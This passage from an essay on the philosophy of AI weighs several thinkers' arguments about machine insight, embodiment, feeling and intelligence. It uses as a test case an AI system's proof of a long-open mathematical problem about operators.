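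Tang's more careful claim is also harder to defend now, at least in mathematics. Checking a counterexample takes logic, but finding one takes an idea of where to look, which mathematicians generally call insight. Tang could reply that 见识 goes beyond language, while a proof can be written down. He also says that morality, feeling and taste grow out of dealings between people, and a theorem about operators is no evidence against that.

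He had left the larger question open. Because AI learned from what humans have put into language, he reasons, it should be able to think whatever they can. If feelings are chemical reactions and nerve signals, it should be able to feel them too. He allows that this may not hold if bodily experience makes human thought different, or if something that reason has never recognised is at work in the human mind. The December result bears on the role of the body, because a system without a human body solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and did so without whatever a body contributes to a mathematician's thinking.

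Guo argues that the mechanism shouldn't matter, since birds fly by flapping their wings and planes by jet propulsion, but both fly. The comparison works well for proofs, because a proof is valid or invalid however someone arrived at it. It works less well for remembering and grieving, because part of what makes something a memory or grief is the history behind it. A man remembers his first day at school only if he was there. If his sister tells him about it in perfect detail, he knows what happened but still doesn't remember it. Similarly, a machine can write a fine letter of condolence without having lost anyone.

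Guo also suspects that people rely on association and pattern-matching more than they like to admit, which would make human thinking more like a language model's. Yet he describes language models as splicing meanings together by probability instead of reasoning from cause to effect. This may be a fair account of how a model picks its next word, but it undersells the result, because models can write proofs that pass a proof checker, which doesn't accept a step just because it sounds plausible.

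Ferraris (2024), in *Intelligence as a human life form*, denies that AI is true intelligence and classes it with the tools that have long served human intelligence and its aims. If intelligence is by definition a form of human life, no theorem could prove him wrong, but then we need another word for whatever found the operator. His point about aims is stronger, because mathematicians had cared about the problem for decades and a machine could solve it without caring about it.

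Wu's work on Greek geometry leads to a similar distinction, because he values a proof for what it does to the person who follows it. This gives him no reason to deny that a machine can prove things. A machine's proof could even train people in freedom, as Euclid's did, if they work through it themselves, and a five-page proof is short enough for specialists to try.
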